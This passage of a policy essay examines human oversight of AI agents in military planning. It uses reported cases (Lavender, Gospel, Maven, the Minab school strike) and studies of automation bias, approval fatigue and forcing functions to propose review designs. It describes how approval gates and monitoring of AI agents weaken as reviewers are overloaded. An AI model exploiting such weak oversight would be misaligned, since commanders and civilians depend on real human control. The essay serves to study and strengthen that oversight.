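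Human staffs also filter, summarise and pass on errors. An intelligence officer reads only some of the reports, and a tired major may hand over "one company" to the next shift without mentioning the cloud. Two human staffs with the same mission would rarely write the same plan. Cemri and colleagues acknowledge that organisations of highly capable people can fail badly if their structure is flawed. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes agent teams' failures as often similar to those of human teams, but potentially more common. None of these studies had agents and military staffs plan the same campaign, so they do not show which would make more of these errors.

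An orchestrator can also reduce errors. Kim and colleagues found that single agents overlooked earlier information in 15.8–25.2 per cent of cases, compared with 8.3 per cent for teams with an orchestrator. Contradictions fell from 12.3–18.7 per cent to 9.1 per cent. On another measure, errors grew 17.2-fold in teams whose agents worked without checking one another, but 4.4-fold under an orchestrator. This comparison is less conclusive because error growth did not significantly predict performance once the researchers accounted for other differences between the teams.

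The best argument for agents is that they can leave a record of their searches, messages and intermediate results, while most conversations in a headquarters leave none. Software can search that record for any fuel delivery that arrives after the raid it is meant to supply. Xie and colleagues added software that traced claims through the agents' messages and intervened when an error began to spread. This software kept the false claim from taking over in at least 89 per cent of runs. A headquarters can also have agents plan the same operation 20 times overnight, which it could not ask its officers to do.

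Someone has to read the record before the commander signs the plan. The logs that Cemri and colleagues studied averaged more than 15,000 lines, so an officer reading 50 lines a minute would need more than five hours to read one of average length. A mistake in the log would not prove that the plan was bad, since Pitre and colleagues found at least one error in 91 per cent of the successful discussions they examined. Richard and colleagues write that a log can show which memories and tools a system used without establishing which of them caused a decision.

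## Human review of AI-supported targeting in Gaza and Iran

The wars in Gaza and Iran provide the most public evidence of how people review targets that software has helped to select. In Gaza, the Israeli military used two decision-support systems, Lavender and Gospel, which pointed analysts to people and buildings. In Iran, US forces used Maven with a language model attached, and accounts of the war describe people using it to find, rank and assign targets. Neither war is an example of officers supervising a team of AI agents, but both can help show whether the person who gives final approval exercises any judgement. Most accounts rely on unnamed officials, so many details remain allegations.

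### Lavender and Gospel

In April 2024, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call published the accounts of six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said an AI system called Lavender rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and at one point marked as many as 37,000 as suspected militants. Another AI system, Gospel, recommended buildings as targets. The officers said that early in the war they spent about 20 seconds reviewing each person Lavender had marked, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, although the army knew that about one in ten entries was wrong.

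If these figures are right, one officer could have reviewed the whole list in about 206 hours, or five working weeks, and some 3,700 people would have been on it by mistake. Checking that a target was male would have removed only the women among them. The officers also described men who shared a name with a militant or used a phone that had once belonged to one, and a 20-second check would miss nearly all of these men.

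The Israeli military disputed this account. It said that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. If they did, the 20 seconds may have been one short step in a longer review, like the 30 seconds taken by a colonel who had spent the previous day on the plan. Records of how many recommendations analysts rejected, and why, would help to settle the dispute, but the military has not published them.

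Later evidence suggests that officers do not always trust what the machine produces. In the *Black Box Warfare* experiment, Israeli military personnel approved strikes more readily on the advice of human intelligence officers than on the output of an AI system. But the experiment used a replica system, so it cannot show what analysts did under pressure in the autumn of 2023.

Slower review would not have changed some of the most consequential decisions. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) describes armed forces using AI to help choose targets and the force used against them, and to assess the danger to civilians. The officers in the +972 report said that commanders had allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant. The military replied that it assesses the expected harm of each strike individually. If the officers were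 right, people set that limit, and an analyst who checked every name carefully would still have applied it.

### Maven in the Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. The first day's rate was about one target every 86 seconds. Stanley credited Maven and a second Pentagon data system with enabling US forces to strike "upwards of 13,000 targets" within weeks.

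The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that Maven combined intelligence, matched units to targets, and generated courses of action, including the direction of attack and the munitions. The software therefore took over part of the selection as well as much of the analysis.

Accounts of the war disagree about whether Claude suggested targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* repeats earlier reports that Claude proposed roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) mentions only that Claude scanned and summarised documents. The figure of 1,000 is close to the number of targets struck that day, so someone may have confused the two.

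Stanley told Congress that the software had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds" and the time needed to synchronise targeting in the region from weeks to hours. These figures presumably describe different stages of targeting. Neither shows how long a person looked at a target before approving it. The rate of one target every 86 seconds doesn't show this either, because US Central Command keeps a list of fixed targets, compiled by the military over decades, that staff can review long before a war.

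Stanley also said of the software, "The question now is not whether it works." Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former State Department official, disagrees with that way of measuring success and told O'Connor that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. By July, Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, had reportedly told the White House that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, yet the war continued. A count of targets also doesn't show how many were military.

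### The strike on the school at Minab

On the first morning of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis published by Just Security, identifies the weapon as a Tomahawk cruise missile, which only the United States is known to operate in this war. A preliminary American assessment found the United States at fault, according to an official quoted by Michigan Public (2026). But the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, and the government has never formally accepted blame. President Trump said in June that he did not think the strike was American, and in July that an American mistake was possible.

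Counts of the dead range from 156 to 182. The highest comes from Iranian state media, which reported 168 children and 14 adults. In March, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175 dead and Michigan Public at least 165. In April, the county prosecutor lowered an earlier official figure of 168 to 156, including 120 students. Airwars (2026), a London group that investigates civilian harm, has identified at least 157 people by name, including 123 children. The lower figures are the most reliable because they come from lists of names, and Airwars found independent sources for 152 of the people on the prosecutor's list.

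The mistake began more than a decade earlier. In 2013, satellite images showed the school building and a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard as parts of one compound. Images from 2016 showed a fence between them and a separate entrance to the school, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. Just Security reports that workers had also removed the watchtowers, opened three public entrances, painted a sports field on the asphalt and decorated the walls in blue and pink. The school had a website or similar online presence for years, and Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings.

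The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies target data to American commands, still labelled the building as part of the base. Its main target database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual data entry. An automated replacement is years behind schedule. The US Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, had pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020.

In 2019, an analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital intelligence tool. The tool had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached the people who develop targets, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation that The Decoder summarises. At least two intelligence databases have never had such a link. An official gives a similar account in the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026), saying that one analyst had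 identified the school as early as seven years before, but that other staffs and agencies did not learn of it. The two reports support each other, though they may share a source.

The analyst had information about the site that never reached the planners. More reviewers would have helped only if one of them had access to the second system or took a fresh look at the site.

Before the war, officers at Central Command reportedly produced the coordinates for the strike from the DIA's data without checking whether it was current. Cohen's CNN article *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* reports that databases contained warnings that intelligence about potential targets in Iran was severely out of date, but senior commanders bypassed the warnings and approved strikes, including the one that hit the school. Two of CNN's sources said the commanders did so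 for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war.

On 28 February, news of bombs falling on Tehran arrived at about 9:40 a.m., and the school's staff began calling parents to ask them to collect their children. At 10:15, state media announced the closure of all schools. Accounts of the strike vary, with times ranging from about 10:00 to 11:20 and either two or three missiles reported to have hit the school.

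Just Security asks whether anyone reassessed the target after the first missile. A teacher who survived said the second hit less than a minute later. If so, nobody could have examined the damage in between, and the only useful review was the one before launch.

### The reviews that could have caught the error

Several people or offices had a chance to notice the school.

| Review | What it could have revealed | What published accounts report |
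|---|---|---|
| Upkeep of the database | The conversion of the building between 2013 and 2016 | People reviewed the site several times, but nobody updated the entry (The Decoder) |
| Target development at Central Command | That the label no longer matched current images | Officers used the old data without checking it (Just Security) |
| Target vetting, an optional check of the underlying intelligence | That the evidence for a military target was old | It is unclear whether anyone requested it (The Decoder) |
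| Legal review | That the target was a protected building | A lawyer who relied on the old label could not have found the error (Just Security) |
| Final look, 24 to 48 hours before the strike | New walls and a separate entrance | Reviewers would normally do this, but nobody has established whether they requested a computer comparison of images (Albergotti) |
| Commander's approval | That the intelligence needed updating | Senior commanders bypassed the warnings (Cohen) |

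The six reviews gave less protection than their number suggests, because several of them began with the same database entry. A lawyer and a commander who both read "military" in that entry had not independently confirmed that the target was military.

The most important gap in this record is whether commanders used the optional vetting. One former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable to skip it for strikes on the first day of a campaign. If commanders skipped it, they removed the review best suited to finding outdated intelligence. If the vetting took place, it also failed, and making it compulsory would be a weaker remedy than it seems.

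### Human error, haste and staff cuts

Albergotti's sources, former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign, blame people, not AI, for the strike. They say analysts overlooked changes in satellite images, and either missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, compares Minab with two American strikes in Afghanistan, one on a medical facility in 2015 that killed at least 42 people and one in 2021 that killed ten civilians. Just Security also mentions the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, in which the United States reportedly relied on an outdated map. These cases show that armed forces can make such errors without a system like Maven.

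The evidence favours this explanation of the mistake's origin. Officials thought an AI system was unlikely to have caused it, and the detailed accounts describe an old database entry rather than an AI recommendation that officers followed. O'Connor lists over-reliance on AI among the causes reported in the media, but does not say what anyone relied on it for.

Albergotti goes further and argues that AI would probably not have made this error, because an internet search or a closer look at the images could have revealed the school. Some targeting experts similarly propose automatically comparing targets with services such as Google Maps and flagging discrepancies for a person to examine. This check could be useful and inexpensive. But software that reads only the target database would repeat the wrong label, and Just Security warns that it would also give the label a false appearance of analytical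 confidence. In the process Albergotti describes, image-comparison software examines a fixed target only after a human reviewer has noticed something odd. If CNN's sources are right, commanders had already dismissed warnings, so another alert would have helped only if they had treated it differently.

A second explanation is that the pace of the campaign left too little time for review. Feldstein says operators have very little time to check the intelligence behind a target, and that mistakes will follow. The New Arab reports that analysts could not update all the information before the strikes began.

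The shortage of time was partly the commanders' own choice. If an analyst needs half an hour to compare a fixed target with a recent image and search for it online, checking 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or about two eight-hour days for 32 analysts. Some targets would take much longer, and the number of available analysts is not public. But haste is a weak excuse, because a school building does not move and the United States chose the date of its attack.

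Maven may have contributed to the shortage even if it did not recommend the school as a target. It let a headquarters strike more targets in a day but did not update old entries. Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from unchallenged false assumptions. He added that AI can speed up such errors when it copies existing military tasks.

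Others blame cuts to civilian protection staff. Congress directed the Pentagon to create the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence in 2022. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sharply reduced its size, which stopped its work on updating no-strike lists, according to Wes Bryant, who led its assessments of civilian harm. Bryant told the Associated Press that people at the Pentagon knew the list was out of date. In Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, he describes basic questions to ask about a target, such as whether it is still military and whether civilians are inside, and says that "none of that happened".

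Bryant worked for the office that Hegseth cut, so he knows the subject but also has a reason to defend the office. The cuts cannot explain the original error, because the school had been separate from the base for years before the centre existed. They may have removed a later chance to correct it, but no published account gives evidence that the centre would have reached this site before February 2026.

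The three explanations are compatible. People left the entry wrong for years, the rush to war discouraged them from checking it, and fewer staff remained to look for civilians. The finding about bypassed warnings, if true, is the most useful for anyone designing oversight, because it means that the process had detected a general problem with the data and that people with the authority to stop chose to continue.

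### Did people make the final decision?

In March, Admiral Cooper defended the use of AI in the war by saying that "humans will always make final decisions" on what to shoot and when, Newswav reported. His statement is consistent with the public record on Minab as far as who gave approval. CNN's sources say senior commanders approved the strikes, and nobody has produced evidence that software launched a missile by itself.

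The review looks less reassuring when judged against the five conditions for a meaningful decision. The commanders were at least formally free to refuse, and they could probably have found time to check a fixed target. They lacked evidence independent of the database, although a recent satellite image would have supplied it. Their understanding is harder to assess. They may not have known about the school, but if CNN is right, they knew or should have known that the intelligence was old.

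This failure differs from automation bias because the commanders apparently accepted an old human judgement stored in a database and overrode a warning about its age. Training officers to be more sceptical of AI would not necessarily have made them heed that warning. They would have needed a reason to stop when a record was doubtful.

The remaining condition, answerability, has been poorly met since the strike. Within a week, analysts had completed the first two stages of the usual damage assessment, which indicated that the United States was responsible. In the third stage, analysts, usually from the DIA, normally review all the relevant intelligence, but by early July nobody had ordered that review. A US official told CNN that the formal investigation was meant to replace it, while another CNN source said both could have happened at the same time.

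An officer from outside Central Command submitted an initial report in April, and Central Command kept it for further review. The official attributed the delay to failures going back years and involving several layers of possible missteps, which is plausible for a case with so many stages. But according to CNN's sources, Central Command also restricted access to interviews with those involved, even though the lessons could have helped commanders who were still launching strikes. After the 2021 strike in Kabul, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and published details in less than a month.

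Lewis considers reviewing an operation's effects more important than whether a person or a machine makes the decision. He argues that without this review, a force cannot know whether its tools are making things better or worse. Likewise, only a record of caught and missed errors could support a claim that human approval protects civilians.

### What witnesses told Congress

On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body in the US House of Representatives, held a hearing on AI in warfare. According to the commission's notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), the hearing covered decision-support systems, autonomous targeting and whether existing law is sufficient. The witnesses were Feldstein, Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA, Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch, Anna Mysyshyn of the Institute for Innovative Governance and Joe Chapa of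 the University of Massachusetts Boston.

Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported witnesses' warnings that human approval may not be enough to guarantee control over AI-enabled decisions. The record of Minab supports this warning, but it gives less support to the idea that AI's speed was the main cause, since the wrong label was years old and the building was a fixed target. Feldstein later told O'Connor that when software does so much of the work of turning intelligence into recommendations, a flaw in its design can cause outsized problems. This concern fits the case better, because databases that do not share corrections are such a flaw, even if the software that reads them works as intended.

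### Who is responsible when everyone relied on someone else?

Responsibility becomes diffuse when each person in a process can reasonably point to someone else. The analyst had recorded the change in 2019. The officers who produced the coordinates could say that the DIA had supplied the data, and the lawyer could say that the file described a base. The commander could say that a staff of specialists had prepared the target. The sailors who fired the missile had only coordinates. In March, people briefed on the investigation told The New York Times (2026) that investigators had not yet established who failed to verify the data.

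Under American doctrine, the duty to verify extends beyond the DIA. Just Security concludes that Central Command's targeting officers, its lawyers and the commanders in the approval chain each share it. Relying on the previous step is therefore a partial excuse at best, and its strength depends on whether the person had any sign that the step had failed. The sailors had no such sign, but the commanders had a written warning, if CNN's sources are right.

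Under criminal law, a war crime of this kind requires intent, so a mistaken belief that the school was a military building would probably rule one out. Commanders can also be liable for their subordinates' crimes if they knew of them or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them. Just Security considered such liability unlikely without evidence that someone had specifically warned commanders about the misclassification. The warnings CNN describes were about the age of the intelligence in general and did not identify this building as a school.

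Dereliction of duty, an offence under American military law, is a better fit. A prosecutor would have to show that a service member had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and neglected it, but would not have to prove intent to hit a school. The bypassed warnings would strengthen such a case because prosecutors could use them to identify a decision and the people who made it, whereas dozens of people who have since changed jobs may share responsibility for failing to update a database over ten years. The offence applies only to uniformed personnel, however, so prosecutors could not use it against a civilian official who cut the staff or a company that designed the software.

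The United States may also have broken the law of war even if no individual committed a crime. Just Security argues that failing to verify a fixed target with current intelligence is a violation separate from the wrongful attack on a school. This makes the state responsible for a process in which every participant made only a small mistake. But such a finding does little to change officers' behaviour unless the government publishes and acts on it.

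A bill introduced in the House on 17 July would require the Pentagon to identify in advance the commanders or operators responsible for authorising, supervising and ending the use of force with AI-enabled systems. Small Wars Journal's *Human Judgment at Machine Speed* (2026) welcomes the aim but warns against reducing responsibility to "who clicks last". In the Minab strike, a rule that blamed only the last person to act could have placed responsibility on the crew that launched the missile, who knew least about the target.

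The bill would also make commanders verify AI-generated targets with a source that does not use AI, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). This requirement might not have saved the school, because the site probably came from a list people had compiled over decades and so might not have been covered. Even if it had been, an officer could have complied by checking the DIA's database, which was wrong but was not an AI system.

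## Designing the work so that people still judge

A law can require officers to check an AI-generated target against another source, but an officer with two minutes and an "approve" button will probably check it badly. Armed forces can also change what officers do before they see the agents' plan, what the plan shows them, and the conditions in which they review it. Researchers have tested some of these changes, mostly on civilians doing short tasks on a screen, but others are still only proposals.

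### Thinking before seeing the answer

Reading the agents' plan anchors an officer's judgment, and the officer can no longer find out what they would have thought without it. A headquarters can limit this effect by having officers write down their own view before they read the plan. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing function because it interrupts quick acceptance and makes people think as they decide. Doctors use similar steps, such as checklists and pauses before a diagnosis.

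Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forcing designs with AI advice. The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. The forcing designs required others to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before the suggestion appeared.

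When the suggestion was wrong, people who saw it straight away followed it 64 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent for people using the forcing designs. The forcing designs raised the share who picked the right ingredient from 8 to 27 per cent. But people with no AI picked it 49 per cent of the time on the same questions, so the designs recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice. Over all the questions, including those with good advice, they made no significant difference to accuracy. They are therefore most useful where following one bad recommendation does more harm than rejecting a few good ones, as with a river crossing.

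Buçinca and colleagues also report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. Participants who liked and trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. The difference in average ratings was small, though. On a five-point scale, people rated their wish to use the system at 3.62 with the forcing designs and 3.78 without them, a gap that could be due to chance. Even a mild dislike matters if an armed force asks users which version of a product they prefer, because it may then buy the version that reduces over-reliance least.

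Forcing designs do not always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three such designs failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on psychiatric assessments of violence risk. They failed particularly with people who do not enjoy hard thinking. *Who Does What?*, a study of the roles people give to language models, mentions findings that such designs can make automation bias worse.

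An officer who forms a view before seeing an AI system's assessment must also be able to keep that view when the assessment is wrong. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), 150 people in Spain judged three criminal cases from witness statements. A supposed AI system gave the wrong assessment in the last case. Of the people who judged that case before seeing the assessment, 66 per cent were right, compared with 37 per cent of those who had already seen it. But after the first group saw the assessment and could confirm or change their answers, only 43 per cent were right. That was not significantly better than the 34 per cent among people who had seen the assessment from the start.

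Only 25 of the 150 participants accepted the wrong verdict outright, while 67 settled on a "medium" probability of guilt. A planner who thought the southern bridge was usable might similarly retreat to "unclear" after reading the agents' plan, and then let the northern plan go ahead. To prevent this, the planner could record the reasons for their first view and later write down which new fact changed it. Mitchell and colleagues point out that such a record is also useful for later analysis. The first view may be wrong, so the purpose of recording it is to expose a difference that someone then has to explain.

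In the experiment closest to military planning, people reviewed whole plans. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) describes how 214 people were given plans that GPT-4o had written for tasks such as analysing product reviews. Three of the five plans contained a deliberate error, such as a missing step. Before giving a final opinion, one group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. Another had to imagine what would happen if the most important step failed or changed. A third group did both and a fourth did neither.

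People who looked for assumptions accepted faulty plans significantly less often than people who answered the what-if question, but not significantly less often than people who had no question. After Ghosh and colleagues adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the assumptions group's odds of giving accurate feedback were less than half those of the no-question group. Ghosh and colleagues still favour the assumptions question, but these conflicting results are a weak basis for choosing it. Participants found the what-if question more helpful, although it did worse in the main comparison. Asking both questions brought no clear benefit, so a headquarters should be wary of adding more prompts.

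### Approval where an error would be serious

Every approval request uses up some attention, and the testers in Anthropic's experiment caught fewer dangerous commands as the requests accumulated. A headquarters should therefore require approval where an error would do serious harm or be hard to undo, and let the agents do the rest within limits. Agents could search databases and draft plans freely, because a bad draft harms nobody until someone acts on it. They would have to stop for approval before moving troops, proposing a target, changing the timetable or reinterpreting the objective.

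The type of action is a poor guide to how serious it is. Richard and colleagues imagine a system that proposes two reassignments. One moves a maintenance unit between support areas, and the other removes the unit screening the main attack an hour before the attack begins. A rule about "unit reassignments" would treat them alike, so the approval rule has to depend on what the unit is doing and when.

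Actions that are each reversible can also add up to a permanent loss. An officer can recall a drone from the northern bridge within minutes, but if every drone goes north for three days, nobody can go back and photograph the southern bridge as it was on the first day. A person should therefore approve the overall plan for collecting intelligence, even if single flights don't need approval.

Software can enforce such limits by checking each action against written rules just before the agent carries it out. Richard and colleagues describe several tools of this kind. A goal like "keep the port usable" is too vague for such tools to check, but they can block any proposed strike within 300 metres of the quays until the commander approves it. Someone has to translate the intent into rules like this, and the agents can still do harm in ways the rules do not cover.

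Two published proposals differ in how often the system must stop for human approval. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026), a design for the Brazilian armed forces, would require approval for every recommendation that could affect operations or weapons, which in a headquarters could be nearly all of them. Annett and Giordano would make approval mandatory at set thresholds of escalation and involve people more deeply as the risk rises. Their approach is more realistic, although neither proposal includes test results.

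If only 20 of the 120 changes an hour during the crossing are serious enough to need approval, the four officers have 12 minutes for each instead of two. But bad minor changes then go through without approval, and minor changes add up. A hundred swaps of fuel trucks, each harmless on its own, could empty the refuelling point, so the agents also need a limit on the total, such as a tenth of a unit's fuel per day.

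### What the plan should show

Developers often respond to over-reliance by having the system explain its answers, with mixed results. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions and a language model's answers. Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Links to sources made them less likely to accept wrong answers and more likely to accept right ones, though explanations increased acceptance of right answers more. People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, but only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers did.

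Sources may help because they make checking easier. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking an answer took less effort than solving the problem. An officer can open a drone photograph in a minute, but judging a long argument for the northern bridge may take as long as planning the crossing.

Some evaluations measure only whether explanations increase trust. *Human augmentation by AI agents in C2* (Sanchez, 2024) describes a usability study from Britain's Machine Speed Command and Control project. Company employees watched an AI system infer hidden enemy positions in the computer game StarCraft II. They trusted the version without explanations least. Their ratings do not show whether they would have noticed a wrong inference.

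A plan should therefore give the source and date of each fact that could change the decision, and separate observations from inferences. For the village on the road to the port, it would list "ten tanks seen on day 1, half the village under cloud" as an observation and "one company" as an inference. For the southern bridge, it would state "load limit not found after three searches" instead of "unsuitable". This makes the plan longer, and the system has to store the source when it first records a fact. Displaying dates is not enough, since commanders reportedly bypassed warnings about old intelligence before the Minab strike. When the image of a fixed target is old, the system should also block approval until someone has looked at a new one.

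People may not know what to do with the information when they are shown where subagents disagree. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged used-car prices with an AI system that combined one assessment based on photographs with another based on technical specifications. People followed the advice more when the display showed that the two assessments agreed, but their decisions did not change when it showed a conflict.

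The AI was right 75 per cent of the time whether its separate assessments agreed or conflicted, so agreement was no reason for extra trust and people who ignored the conflicts lost nothing. Conflicts in a military plan can matter much more, because a convoy that arrives two days after the raid it supplies is itself an error. The experiment still suggests that officers may be impressed when three subagents agree, even if all three rely on the same old survey. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate assessments only when they conflict, explaining the conflict and stating what it means for reliability. For the raid, the display would read: "Helicopters need 60,000 litres on day 4. The convoy arrives on day 6. One date must change."

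The order of the options can influence a commander too, just as the fingerprint examiners spent longest on whichever print came first. The system could present distinct options without ranking them and state how they differ. For example, one might cross in the north, another in the south if the engineers confirm the load limit, and a third by ferry. The commander then has more to read and loses the benefit of a ranking that may be good. The system could instead reveal its ranking after the commander has made a provisional choice.

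### Someone to argue against the plan

A staff that has worked on a plan for days may stop questioning it, and agents that share a memory may never question it at all. A headquarters can ask another agent or a separate group of officers, often called a red team, to argue against the plan.

Whoever is assigned to argue against a plan needs a real case to make. According to research summarised in *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026), appointed devil's advocates can struggle to argue for views they do not hold, and their objections may be superficial. The paper also describes an experiment in which a language model in this role improved groups' risk predictions under certain conditions. Researchers could check whether those predictions were correct, which is not possible for much of a campaign plan.

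Rank makes dissent harder. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) put 96 people into groups of three "seniors" and one "junior". In one version, a language model regularly questioned the majority's view, which made the atmosphere more flexible and the participants more satisfied. In another, the model also presented the junior's objections as its own. The juniors then took part more but felt less safe and less satisfied.

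Lee and colleagues focused on how participants experienced the discussion, so their results do not show that the groups made better decisions. They do suggest that an anonymous channel is a poor substitute for a commander who listens to captains. If a captain knows that the southern bridge is strong enough, the general needs to hear it from the captain and ask how the captain knows.

An opposing agent, like one that plays the enemy in a war game, should have its own sources and preferably run on a different model. A human team should have a telephone and a specific task, such as making the best case for the southern crossing. The main drawback is that this takes experienced officers' time. Weak objections also do some harm, because a commander who hears many of them may stop listening.

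### Protecting the reviewer's time and independence

Reviewers need enough time to judge a plan, even when it is well presented. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes an experiment in which experts assessed tissue images with AI advice. They gave roughly equal weight to their own first assessment and the AI's, but the AI's influence grew under time pressure. This supports limiting how much each person reviews.

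If a serious change takes ten minutes to check, four officers can review 24 an hour. When the agents produce more than that, the system should queue the rest and show officers the most urgent first, or a commander should openly delegate more of the changes to the agents. Some useful changes will expire in the queue. A headquarters could set the hourly cap by planting known errors and finding the review rate at which officers begin to miss them.

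Reviewers also need breaks and rotation because they get tired. Mitchell and colleagues propose spreading long or high-stakes tasks over several people and moving reviewers between work with AI and work without it. Teams lose some knowledge of the operation at each handover, but newcomers notice problems the previous team no longer sees, as Harrell described. Letting shifts overlap by half an hour would keep some of that knowledge and some of the newcomers' fresh view.

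Regular planning without AI is meant to preserve the skills that reviewers need. If a nine-person plans cell spends two days planning an operation by hand four times a year, the practice takes 72 officer-days a year. That is a lot for a busy headquarters, but it also prepares the staff to work if an enemy cuts the network. Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular practice without specifying how often, and the right interval probably differs between spotting vehicles in images and planning a campaign. Training in AI may also help, though the West Point experiment could not establish that it made cadets more careful.

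Reviewers should gain nothing from approving a plan. An officer whose superiors count finished plans has a reason to approve them, so Mitchell and colleagues would remove such targets and keep the people who benefit from a plan out of its review. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people withheld judgement 35 per cent of the time without AI advice but only 1 per cent of the time with it. When money depended on their accuracy, the figure with advice rose only to 7 per cent, but people overrode the advice more often and were more accurate. Officers rarely learn whether a rejected plan would have worked, so a headquarters would have to reward good reasons instead of good results.

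Refusing also has to be about as easy as approving. In the criminal-case experiment, people who confirmed the AI's assessment could move straight on, while those who disagreed had to make another choice. Agudo and colleagues copied this design from software that Catalan officials use to rate prisoners' risk of reoffending, and those officials reportedly disagree with the software only 3.2 per cent of the time. A headquarters could ask for a one-sentence reason for approvals as well as refusals. It could also keep the last approved plan ready as a fallback and leave refusals out of performance reports. Some officers will then refuse sound plans, so someone should review their reasons.

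### The river plan with four changes

Suppose the corps makes four of these changes before it approves the crossing. The times are rough estimates.

| Change | What officers do | Added delay | Officers' time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own view first | The commander and two planners each write down which crossing they expect to choose, why, and what they still need to know. | 45 min | 2 h 15 min |
| Approval points | One officer checks the meaning of "usable", the drone plan and the timetable, for ten minutes each. | 30 min | 30 min |
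| Sources and conflicts shown | One planner reads the evidence behind the main assumptions and makes two telephone calls. | 50 min | 50 min |
| Opposing team | Two officers spend two hours on the case for the southern bridge, then half an hour arguing it before the commander. | 2 h 30 min | 5 h 30 min |
| Total | | 4 h 35 min | 9 h 5 min |

When the planners write down their own view, at least one of them will probably ask whether the southern bridge can carry tanks. Before any agent proposes a strike near the cranes, people decide at the approval point for "usable" that the cranes must survive. The evidence display shows how few searches concerned the southern bridge, and the opposing team calls the engineer who has measured it. The commander may still choose the north, but knows that the south was possible. None of the four changes would show that the same request might have produced a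 different plan on another run.

The delay is about 2 per cent of the ten days the commander has allowed. If the agents need an hour, the corps has a reviewed plan in less than six hours, while a division's plans cell needs about two days to produce one by hand. The corps could save more time by having officers write down their views while the agents work.

### Would a faster opponent win?

An opponent who skips all these steps could act four and a half hours sooner. The American strategist John Boyd gave the best-known account of why that matters. In his model, which Richard and colleagues summarise, each side observes, orients itself, decides and acts, and the side that completes this cycle faster gains an advantage. While the corps debates, the enemy might blow up both bridges and make the corps's plan useless, however careful it was.

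Boyd's cycle includes orientation, in which experience and context shape how a commander sees the situation. A commander who approves a plan without understanding it saves time by skipping much of that step, and may then be slow to see why the plan is failing.

Bad plans also cause delays. Suppose tanks have to turn back from a flooded road and the corps loses a day. A review that takes 4 hours 35 minutes then saves time on average if it prevents such a failure in more than about one plan in five. If the corps would lose three days, about one plan in 16 is enough. Better agents will make fewer such errors, so review may eventually take more time than it saves. The case for review would then depend on what this calculation leaves out, including the lives of soldiers and civilians.

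A review often delays the operation by less time than the review itself takes. Headquarters can send a warning order, a short notice that lets units prepare before the full plan is ready. If the tanks need ten hours to reach the river and the first stretch of road is the same for both bridges, officers can finish the review while the tanks drive that stretch.

The objection is strongest for decisions that really cannot wait, and these differ widely within one operation.

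| Decision | When delay starts to do harm | Where human judgement fits |
|---|---|---|
| Firing at an incoming missile | Seconds | Mostly in rules that commanders set beforehand |
| Striking a launcher that may drive away | Minutes | In prior limits and a short check of the target |
| Sending the last bridging unit north during the crossing | About 15 minutes | With one officer who has few other decisions to make |
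| Choosing the crossing | Hours | In a full review while troops prepare |
| Striking a fixed building in a planned campaign | Usually days | In a full review, with recent images |
| Setting the objective and the acceptable losses | Days or longer | With the commander, before the agents start |

Most of a campaign plan belongs in the lower half of this table, and so did the strike on the school at Minab.

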